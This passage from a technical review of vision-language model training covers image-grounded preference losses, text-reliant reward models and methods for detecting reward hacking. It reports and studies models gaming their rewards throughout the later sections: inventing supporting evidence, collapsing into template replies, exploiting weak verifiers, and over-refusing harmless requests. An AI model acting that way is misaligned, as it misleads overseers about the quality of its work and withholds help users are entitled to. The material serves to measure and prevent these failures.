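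They conclude that the model had learned preferences about text from DPO and neglected the image. The result fits that explanation, but two training runs that both change a model little will look alike whatever the model learned, and ordinary DPO had barely improved this one. Its score rose from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and its hallucination rate fell from 58% to 56%, about two answers out of 96.

Their method adds two terms to the DPO loss. Let $h_\theta(y\mid I)$ be the same log-ratio between policy and reference model as before, with the image now written out, and let $I^-$ be a damaged copy of the image. The new terms are

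$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w\mid I) - h_\theta(y_w\mid I^-)\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w\mid I) - \delta\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. The total loss is the plain sum of these two and the ordinary DPO loss.

The image term compares the preferred answer's log-ratio with the true image to its log-ratio with a damaged one. If the policy makes the answer more likely by the same factor with both images, the log-ratios cancel and the loss stays at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss falls only if the answer's probability grows by a larger factor with the true image. The anchor pushes the preferred answer's probability above its level in the reference model, which counteracts likelihood displacement.

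| Training of Bunny-3B | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with hallucinations (%) | Object HalBench: descriptions with invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
| DPO and both terms | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

The image term has a larger effect than the anchor, and on Object HalBench their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that the anchor discourages the policy from satisfying the image term by making the answer slightly less likely with the true image and much less likely with the damaged one.

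About half of the gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with a false premise, such as asking what the rider is wearing when there is no rider. The score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17, although there are only 12 of them. Training on corrections had little effect on this kind of question. In a human evaluation on the same benchmark, experts preferred the DPO model's answer for only 11% of the questions.

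Part of the improvement came from describing less of the image. On AMBER, Bunny hallucinated in 58.9% of its answers after DPO and 37.7% after the full method, but its coverage of the labelled objects also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%. The trade-off was better for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where hallucination fell from 34.5% to 24.5% and coverage from 55.1% to 52.4%, still slightly above the untrained model's 51.8%.

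The choice of damaged image matters. Wang and colleagues got their best results by randomly cropping "0-20%" of the original. This wording is ambiguous, but they describe the result as having too little visual information, which suggests that the crop keeps a small piece. With the crop, 27.0% of descriptions contained invented objects, compared with 40.7% with an unrelated image, probably because unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

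The image term is itself coarse because it applies to the whole preferred answer, including statements that are also true of the damaged image. A small crop may still show the motorcycle, and "Nobody is riding it" remains true of a crop that shows only sky. The policy can also lower the loss by learning to recognise crops, without checking any claim against the picture.

### Reward models that hardly need the image

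Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, ran a similar test on reward models using three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. POVID's makers created its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into good ones, and RLHF-V uses human corrections. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter InternVL2 model on each dataset to score answers, then measured how often it gave the preferred answer in new pairs the higher score. The training and test sets shared no images.

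| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A text-only reward model identified the human correction in 85.5% of RLHF-V's pairs, only 1.5 points less often than the model that received images. Length explains part of this, since the corrected answer is longer in 67.8% of the pairs. (Annotators therefore did not mainly delete text, which was a concern about correction data.) But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths, text-only models lost only a little accuracy, so the wording must contain other clues.

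The clues don't carry over from one dataset to another. Averaged over the three datasets, the reward models with images were right 91.4% of the time on pairs from the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on RLHF-V got 67.5% on VLFeedback, and the one trained on POVID got 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. The amount of data was not the main cause, because a model trained on only 5,000 VLFeedback questions, about as many as RLHF-V has, still did better on other datasets than the RLHF-V model (78.4% against 71.3%).

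To link these failures to reliance on text, they split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model got each pair right. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. This gap probably overstates the reliance on text, because some pairs are hard for any model and the two models shared their starting weights and training data.

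Their remedy trains both models side by side and gives more weight to pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only model's loss, the weight is

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

If the losses are 0.3 with the image and 0.1 without it, the pair gets a weight of 0.25. If the text-only loss is 1.2 instead, the weight is 0.8. After training, the developer discards the text-only model. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

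They also tested each reward model by having it pick one of 64 answers that InternVL2-8B wrote to each question. With the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, the score on MM-Vet fell from 43.4 without selection to 39.9, although faithfulness on a version of MMHal-Bench improved from 3.26 to 3.55. With the reweighted model, the scores were 44.5 and 3.61. So a reward model trained on careful human corrections can still favour answers that are worse overall. However, the ordinary model learned from the corrections only as whole-answer preferences, and the result doesn't apply directly to RLHF-V's own training, which uses DPO and gives extra weight to the corrected words.

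### Critiques before scores

Another way to tie a score to the image is to have the reward model critique an answer before scoring it. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 annotators rank answers and write down their reasons, which GPT-4o expanded into full critiques. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to write such critiques, and a scoring layer learned to compute a score from the image, question, answer and critique. The training loss adds the next-token loss on the critique to the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores. The scoring layer is trained on the expanded human critiques but uses the model's own critiques after training.

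They tested it on 170 pairs from their own data. The last column is the number of questions for which the model ranked every pair of answers correctly.

| Judge | Pairs (%) | Questions with every pair right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 50 |
| Reward model without critiques | 75 | 50 |
| Critiques learned from the short notes | 79 | 57 |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85 | 67 |
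| The same model, given human critiques in the test | 93 | 87 |

The bottom row suggests that accurate critiques matter more than any other part of the design. But the people who wrote those critiques had also decided the rankings, so the critiques partly reveal the correct label. With critiques, accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on long answers but fell from 79% to 71% on short ones. There were ten questions of each kind.

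The model did much worse on VL-RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. It averaged 50.2%, against 62.4% for GPT-4o, and scored 50.5% on pairs that test hallucination, about the same as guessing. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes a model of the same size that outputs only a score and reached 65.8% overall. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists another, Skywork-VL-Reward, at 73.0% overall and 79.8% on hallucination. A reward model can therefore do well without critiques, but these models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques are useless.

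A critique can also draw the score away from the image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and added an ordinary explanation that supported the answer. Across 14 judge models from five families, these explanations made the judges more willing to accept wrong answers. A policy trained against such a judge can raise its reward by arguing more convincingly. A judge's own critique could mislead it in the same way if the critique begins by agreeing with the answer. *MJ1* (2026) tries to prevent this by ordering the judge's steps. The judge notes what each image shows before it considers the answers, then extracts the claims, checks them against its notes and scores last.

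Benchmark rankings are only a rough guide when choosing a reward model. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labelled comparisons in six areas. The most accurate models in early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 72% of them right. Newer models have replaced both, but reward models with equal scores can still reward different things. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Li, Fan and colleagues trained two scoring layers on separate halves of the same data. The two tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucination. Retraining on the policy's own answers, labelled by a verifier, reduced hallucination in captions but lowered the score on every reward benchmark.

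### How a video model's reliance on frame order changed

Most of this evidence compares finished models, but *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) followed one model during training. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos, and regularly tested it on 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, taken from another source. The model answered each question twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames shuffled. An unchanged answer suggests that the model isn't using the frame order.

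The reward was

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. The indicator $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Without the penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed at 75% to 78% until about step 16, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. With $\lambda = 1$, the share rose to 89% and later fell to 67%. With $\lambda = 2$, it fell sooner but fluctuated more.

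The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu took three checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with $\lambda = 1$. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when this training started before the rise, ended at 74% to 78% when it started during the rise, and stayed at 78% to 88% when it started afterwards.

The accuracy figures make the benefit less clear. In this table, the last column is the difference between the two before it.

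| Penalty $\lambda$ | Unchanged answers (%) | Correct answers (%) | Correct and unchanged (%) | Correct and changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

The stronger penalty added 13 points of correct answers that depended on frame order and removed 40 points of correct answers that didn't. Xu interprets the loss as accuracy that the shortcut had inflated, but the reward values could explain it more simply. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, while a correct answer that stays correct when the frames are shuffled earns $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.9, as it was for both penalties in the study, a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that doesn't depend on the order. A smaller penalty, such as 0.5, would still have favoured answers that depend on the order without rewarding wrong answers more than correct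 ones.

An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the video, because shuffling leaves every frame intact and a single frame may be enough to answer some questions. The answers to the original and shuffled videos also agree more often if the model gets better at both. A run with a blank video would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. The penalty and the measurement use the same kind of shuffling, so the share of unchanged answers may fall partly because the model has learned to react to shuffled frames.

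Xu acknowledges that the study covers one model and one form of penalty. The most useful practical finding is that the change came in the first 24 steps of a 500-step run. A developer who tests only the finished model would find the problem when it is harder to reverse.

Rewarding a model for responding to a swapped input can also fail before training begins. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) studied models that take sound as well as images, and considered rewarding answers that change when the relevant input is swapped but not when the other one is. A check before training showed that every response would have earned zero. Once the model had written its response, its preference between answers depended far more on that text than on the sound or images.

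### The image-swap test

A developer can check a policy or a reward model for this problem by changing the image and keeping everything else the same.

1. Collect at least 200 questions that need the image. For each image, find a partner for which the same question has a different answer, such as a motorcycle with a rider and one without.
2. Prepare four altered versions of each item: the partner image, a blank image, a crop that removes what the question is about, and a crop of similar size that removes something else.
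3. Run both the starting model and the trained model on the original and all four versions. Let the model write a new answer each time, since text it has already written can outweigh the new image.
4. Score every answer against the correct answer for the original image. For the partner image, also score it against the partner's own correct answer.

The comparison with the starting model is essential because some questions are easy to guess without the image. Suppose the starting model gets 75% right with the original images and 45% with blank ones, and the trained model gets 80% and 65%. Training has raised the score 5 points, but the part of the score that depends on the image has halved, from 30 points to 15. With 200 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so small differences are weak evidence of a real change.

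| Result after training | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The score with blank images rises towards the normal score | The model has learned which answers are typical | Add image pairs with opposite answers to the training data |
| The starting model also does well with blank images | The questions give the answers away | Replace those questions |
| Answers change to fit the partner image | The model uses what the image shows | Look for errors in single words or claims |
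| Answers stay the same with the partner image but change with a blank one | The model notices that the picture is missing but makes little use of its content | Treat this as a failure, whatever the blank-image score |
| The model still names an object that the crop has removed | It fills in what the scene suggests | Check that the rest of the picture doesn't reveal the object |
| Both crops change the answers equally often | The model is reacting to cropping in general | Rely on the partner images |

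A reward model can be tested by keeping two answers fixed and changing only the image. "A woman is riding it" should score higher than "Nobody is riding it" with one photo and lower with the other. The test should use only which answer scores higher for each photo, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't put scores for different images on a common scale. A reward model that uses only text will score the same answer higher both times, so it will get half of the comparisons right but never both in a pair. The share of pairs with both comparisons right is therefore more informative, and guessing would give 25%.

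The test can mislead if the conditions differ in more than the image, or if it relies on blank images alone. *The Cost of Language* (2026) gave judges with and without the image different reasoning settings and length limits, so its comparison could not isolate the effect of the image, as the paper acknowledges. A blank image can change a judge's behaviour just by being there. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of whether judges use the question, image and answer together, separates the effect of adding any image from the effect of what an irrelevant image shows. Testing models trained with damaged images takes extra care, since a model trained on mDPO's crops may do well on cropped images only because it has learned to recognise cropping.

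### Combining image-based training with finer labels

If the test shows that answers follow the partner image but still contain wrong colours or counts, the model is using the picture, and segment labels address those errors. If a reward model scores the same answer higher whichever image it receives, finer labels are likely to teach it more rules about text, so the data or the loss should change first. A developer who finds both problems has a reason to combine the two approaches.

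*CHiP* (2025) adds a preference between images to a loss that compares whole answers, segments and tokens. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* ties the image and text comparisons together more closely by comparing the words that describe an edited part of the image. OPA-DPO combines corrections with an image term, and its answers became much more repetitive without that term.

On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 11.6% when trained with OPA-DPO, compared with 24.5% when trained with mDPO, which uses whole-answer labels. The difference can't be attributed to finer labels, because OPA-DPO also fine-tuned the model on corrected answers first, and its coverage was lower (47.9% against 52.4%). Removing the image term from OPA-DPO shows how much that term adds to corrections, but leaves open how much corrections add when the image term is already in place.

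## Detecting reward hacking during training

Comparing the proxy reward with an independent measure of quality is most useful during training, when a developer can still correct the run. The image-swap test is one such measure, but it detects only neglect of the image, and a model can also learn to refuse, pad its responses or repeat itself.

### The curve of reward against quality

The standard measurements come from text models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a six-billion-parameter reward model stand in for human annotators, because human labels are expensive. Its scores counted as true quality, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of its comparisons. When Gao and colleagues trained a policy against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. They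 call this overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, true quality followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak lies where $\log d = \alpha/b - 1$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, quality peaks at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 20 and is back at its starting level by about 148.

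At any given distance from the reference model, true quality was the same with or without a penalty on divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that distance can't be compared across methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference model than picking the best of many samples does.

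*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-type methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true quality is at most

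$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread in quality among answers, and $p$ the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise the bound. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to the useful divergence. Experiments on text models, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted shape closely. But the labels in this theoretical model reflect true quality plus random noise, so the bound doesn't account for a systematic bias such as a preference for longer answers.

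These studies all use a model to judge quality, but in robotics a program can check whether a task is complete. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot on an assembly task with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The vision-language model often reported success too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the part.

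### A controlled study of vision-language models

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on safety questions. Each question pairs an image with a request, and the model should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. They fine-tuned each model on 2,439 examples, trained it with GRPO on 649 prompts, and tested it on 320 questions, of which 239 were harmless. A smaller set of experiments used questions about charts.

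They compared three rewards, each of which uses more information than the one before.

The outcome-only reward function is given whether each request is risky and checks whether the answer contains a refusal phrase. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless one earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. The policy has to judge the risk itself. If it assigns probability $p$ to a request being risky, refusing earns $4.5p - 1.5$ on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds one third.

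This reward also doesn't measure the content of an answer. It subtracts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 if the answer is longer than five words. A careful 100-word answer to a harmless question therefore scores 0.6 points, while any six words that aren't a refusal score 1.54.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the choice between answering and refusing, and adds $3\sqrt{c}$ points, where $c$ is the share of a reference answer's words that also appear in the model's answer. An answer that contradicts the reference can still score well. If the reference is "Nobody is riding the motorcycle", then "A woman is riding the motorcycle" contains four of its five words and earns 2.68 of the 3 points.

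The evidence-aware reward adds a list of about 19 visible things in each image. An answer gains points for words on the list and loses points for words in neither the list nor the reference. Word matching can't distinguish a red motorcycle and a grey car from a grey motorcycle and a red car. In the chart experiments, a semantic judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, checked the answer's claims against the image.

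All of these rewards are automated, and none comes from human preferences, so the percentages below are weak evidence of how often a model trained on human judgements would hack its reward. The measures still apply to such a model, because they need only a proxy reward, a starting model and a separate judge.

### Four measures and what they can prove

Qwen3-VL-235B also served as the judge in the final tests, where it saw the image, the question, its risk label and the reference answer. It flagged an answer as hacked if, for example, the answer was generic, refused needlessly or fell back on a stock phrase. In separate comparisons it scored the answers of the starting model and the trained model from 0 to 10. Yao and colleagues define four measures from these verdicts:

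- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's answers that the judge flags.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only among questions where the trained model's answer earns more proxy reward than the starting model's.
- The reward-oracle gap is the trained model's average quality score minus the starting model's. A negative gap means that quality fell.
- The worse rate is the share of questions on which the trained model's answer scores lower than the starting model's.

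Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers, a hacking rate of 30%. The reward rose on 400 of the questions, and 180 of those answers were flagged, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 45%. On the other 600 questions, 120 answers were flagged, a rate of 20%. Failures are more common where the reward rose, which is a good reason to distrust the reward.

Yao and colleagues go further and conclude from such gaps that training creates failures. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because neither rate shows whether the starting model had already failed on the same question. In the invented case, the starting model might have needlessly refused 160 of those 180 requests at length. If the trained model refuses them in fewer words, it loses less to the length penalty and its reward rises, but only 20 of the failures are new. All 180 could also be new, and the two rates would not change. A developer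 can settle the matter by having the judge flag both models' answers and counting how many went from sound to hacked and how many went the other way.

The study contains better evidence that training did harm. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose while its quality fell steadily, ending 0.98 points below the starting model's. The choice of reward also changed the hacking rate by 17 points in models with the same starting point.

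### Results by reward and model size

| Hacking rate on clear-cut questions (%) | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware reward | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Keyword evidence added | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Checking the answer helped at every size, and larger models hacked less. Adding keyword evidence made results slightly worse each time. A difference of 2.2 points is only about seven answers out of 320, so no single comparison in the bottom row is convincing. The harm is more plausible because it appeared in all four models, but they answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent.

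With the answer-aware reward, average quality held steady or improved at every model size, with gains of 0.01 to 0.48 points, yet 26% to 42% of answers scored lower than the starting model's. Some of these declines are probably noise, since the percentages count any drop, however small. Comparing two sets of answers from the starting model would show how much. With the outcome-only reward, even the 32B model did worse on 54.9% of the questions.

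When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to both the training and test sets, the 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware one. They attribute the increase to the reward's behaviour at the boundary between safe and unsafe. The outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it, but the answer-aware reward favours answering, and the rate rose by almost as much with it. Harder test questions could explain part of the increase.

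### Over-refusal, fabricated evidence and template collapse

The study describes three kinds of hacking, and a single answer can show more than one.

Over-refusal results directly from a reward that makes refusing less risky for the model than answering. A developer should measure it on harmless questions alone, because the overall refusal rate can hide it. If three quarters of requests are harmless, a perfect model refuses 25% of all requests, but so does a model that refuses a quarter of the harmless requests and a quarter of the risky ones.

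Fabricated evidence is harder to detect because the final answer may be right, as in the earlier chart example. A model can also earn reward by naming objects that are in the image but play no part in its reasoning, as when a stock refusal adds that the image contains knives. Detecting either problem requires a judge model or a person to compare the explanation with the image.

In template collapse, the model gives nearly the same reply whatever the image shows. Yao and colleagues count refusals of at most 20 tokens as a sign of it. To provoke it, they built an extreme reward that does not depend on whether the request is risky. It gives 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else.

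They used this reward to compare three algorithms on models of up to eight billion parameters. With GRPO, the judge flagged between 48% and 53% of answers. With RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group, the judge flagged 67% to 68%. With DAPO, the flagged share fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resists reward hacking because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks extreme rewards. If one of eight answers contains the sentence that earns 5 points and the other seven get −1, RLOO gives the high-scoring answer an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it 2.65.

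Their advice is to use GRPO when the reward may be unreliable, but dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify a small bias when the answers are otherwise tied. If seven answers score 1.00 and one scores 1.01 because it is a word shorter, GRPO again gives the winner an advantage of 2.65, while RLOO gives it 0.01. GRPO was also the slowest of the three to gain reward, so it may have been following the same course as the others but progressed less in the two passes over the data. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would test this.

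### One unreliable part of a reward

On charts, adding the semantic judge to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%, whereas keyword evidence had raised it on the safety questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence helps only if the check on it is reliable. They are probably right, but the two experiments differed in task as well as verifier. The semantic judge in the chart reward was also the same model as the judge in the final test, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Min and colleagues' test for hacking has the same weakness, because PERCEVAL supplied both the penalty and the measurement. Running both verifiers on both tasks, with a different final judge, would test the conclusion better.

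Splitting a reward into more parts helps only as far as each part is checked reliably, and each new part gives the model something else to exploit. For example, if a separate score for visual evidence counts words, it rewards the model for mentioning things whether or not the image shows them, even though it seems more precise than a single score for the whole answer.

A weak verifier for one task can also harm performance on other tasks trained in the same run. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a reinforcement learning run that mixed several kinds of visual task. The verifier for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but those for general questions about single images and about several images were not. On the single-image questions, reward rose without any gain in accuracy. On the multi-image questions, the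 model found shortcuts that the verifier repeatedly failed to detect. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing, and benchmark scores in those subjects dropped sharply.

The GLM team attributes the collapse to the multi-image verifier. The cause isn't certain, because the run had two weak verifiers and there was no matching run with one of them repaired. The explanation does fit the team's finding that training on one kind of task usually changes performance on others.

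Some hacks were easy to recognise by reading the outputs. After more than 500 iterations of a pilot run, the model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some judge models accepted it. The team recommends testing each verifier like any other program, using real model outputs from the domain it covers. Developers can add every hack they find in a transcript to those tests.

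### How hacking begins

To study when hacking begins, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge for text answers. The judge's ordinary score was the clean reward, and answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, got a bonus of 0.5. They dated the onset to the first step when two signals had both crossed a threshold: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

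Six of the eight runs led to hacking, which began between step 68 and step 478. Features that often accompanied good answers early in training increased sooner. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, increased last. Late onsets are a reason to keep checking through the whole run, but hacking can also start early. Xu's video model stopped responding to frame order within the first 24 steps.

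Monitors that read the outputs of one training step at a time did not flag reward hacking in three of the six runs. Such monitors can miss a problem that is visible only as a change over time. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones detected it in all six runs, and the better version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average in locating it.

Benchmarks with AI judges can also fail to reveal reward hacking. After training with the self-praise bonus, one model scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without it. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the model scored higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the hacked style happened to suit the Arena-Hard judge.

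### A monitoring routine

The preparation comes before training:

1. Set aside at least 300 image questions that training will not use, with harmless, risky and ambiguous ones in known proportions. With 300 questions, a rate near 20% is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way.
2. Save two answers to each question from the starting model. The differences between the two sets show how much every measure varies without any training.
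3. Choose a judge from a different model family than any model in the reward, and give it the image and a reference answer.
4. Have people label about 200 answers and compare their labels with the judge's.
5. Write down the rules for stopping.

The fourth step matters because ready-made judges differ greatly in how often they wrongly flag clean answers. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking in text and found rates from 2% to 35%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hacked and a judge catches 45 of them. About 70% of its alarms are correct if it wrongly flags 2% of the clean answers, but only about 12% are correct if it wrongly flags 35%. People need to repeat the comparison during the run, as the policy's answers change.

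Xu's result is a reason to check every five updates or so at the start. After the first fifty, every 25 may be enough.

| Measure at each check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge's quality score, next to the proxy reward | Reward rises while quality stalls or falls | Biases that the judge shares with the reward |
| Answers that went from sound to hacked | More new failures than repaired ones | Faults that the judge overlooks in both |
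| Median length, longest answers, and share cut off at the limit | A steady drift in either direction | Padding that replaces content of the same length |
| Refusals of harmless and of risky requests, counted separately | Refusals of harmless requests rise | Evasive answers without a refusal phrase |
| Share of answers with the same first five words, and phrases repeated within an answer | One opening spreads across unrelated images | Templates with varied wording |
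| Divergence from the reference model | A faster rise than in earlier runs that went well | Small changes with large effects on behaviour |

Divergence is worth recording even when the reward includes no penalty for it. The GLM team, which dropped the penalty because it held back the model's abilities, reports that divergence grows faster in vision-language models than in text models. No single value is safe for every method, so a developer should compare divergence only between runs of the same kind.

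At every second or third check, people should read about 100 answers beside their images. Half should be a random sample, and half should be the answers whose reward has risen most since training began, because hacks are most likely to appear there. The random half gives the fairer estimate of how common a fault is, but even if those 50 answers contain no fault, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

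The following rules for stopping are starting points, and the variation between the two sets of starting answers shows how far to tighten or loosen them:

- Pause if the reward has risen over two checks in a row and judged quality has fallen by more than its sampling error.
- Pause if refusals of harmless requests double, or if one opening becomes several times as common as it was.
- During a pause, have people read the early and late answers to the same images side by side, since the alarm may be false.
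- If they confirm the hack, go back to a checkpoint from before it appeared, repair the reward and continue from there. Xu's penalty worked much better before the shortcut had formed than afterwards.
- If there is no alarm, keep the checkpoint with the best judged quality, even if a later one has a higher reward.

Picking the best of twenty checkpoints by the judge's score also favours checkpoints that the judge overrates. The chosen model therefore needs a final test on new questions, preferably with human raters.

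## Testing whether finer feedback made the difference

A final test can show that a trained model improved. Showing that finer feedback caused the improvement also requires a measure on which the model can't score better just by saying less, and a comparison model whose training differed only in how fine the feedback was. Published results often lack one or both.

### What the benchmarks reward by accident

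CHAIR, the metric behind Object HalBench, reports the share of descriptions that contain an invented object and the share of object mentions that are invented. Both measure precision (how much of what the model says is right) but not recall (how much of what is in the image the model mentions).

Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. Then 23% of descriptions that mention 5 objects will contain an invented one, compared with 54% of descriptions that mention 15. A model could therefore more than halve its hallucination rate per description by mentioning a third as many objects, even though each mention is as likely to be invented as before.

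FaithScore, which splits an answer into single facts and checks each one, has the same weakness. In Jing and Du's tests, two InstructBLIP models got the best scores on both metrics. They invented objects in about 4% of descriptions, compared with 6.2% for FGAIF, but their descriptions were about a quarter shorter. On MMHal-Bench, however, InstructBLIP hallucinated in 58% of its answers, compared with 36% for FGAIF.

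Because POPE asks only yes/no questions, a model's bias toward either answer affects its score. The original seven-billion-parameter LLaVA answered "yes" 99.2% of the time and had an accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing, but its F1 score was 66.4. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024), an audit of hallucination benchmarks, found that such biases made results on closed questions inconsistent between equivalent versions of a test.

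A model's yes/no accuracy can also fall while its descriptions improve. In *Beyond Saying Less*, DPO slightly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined score for accuracy and coverage in AMBER descriptions, from 76.5 to 77.7, but lowered its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 83.9% to 71.8%. In *Beyond Seeing*, DPO reduced the share of LLaVA's AMBER answers that contained hallucinations from 35.9% to 25.2%, but the model's POPE score fell slightly because it missed more of the objects that were there.

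MMHal-Bench uses open-ended questions, which are closer to ordinary use. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score highly, and they recommend reporting LLaVA-Bench scores as well.

### The disagreement over GPT-4 as a judge

When Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, the available version of GPT-4 could not take images, so they had it grade each answer using the question, a list of object categories in the image and one human-written answer. They report that its judgments of whether answers from two models contained a hallucination matched human judgments in 94% of cases.

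When Yu and colleagues tested RLHF-V, however, they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations because the text it was given about each image was incomplete. They kept its ratings of informativeness but had people check for hallucinations. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that researchers manually checked answers that had won or lost on the benchmark and disagreed with the score in about 20% of cases. GPT-4 had both missed hallucinations and flagged valid answers. The researchers then built a version in which GPT-4o is given the image.

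These findings can all be true, because the agreement rate depends on which answers people check. One of the two models in the 94% figure was the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, and the questions were chosen to make it hallucinate. Jing and Du report that GPT-4 flagged 84% of that model's answers. If that rate is about right, a judge that flagged everything would agree with people on about 84% of those answers. Agreement is harder to reach on answers from better models, where errors are rarer and smaller.

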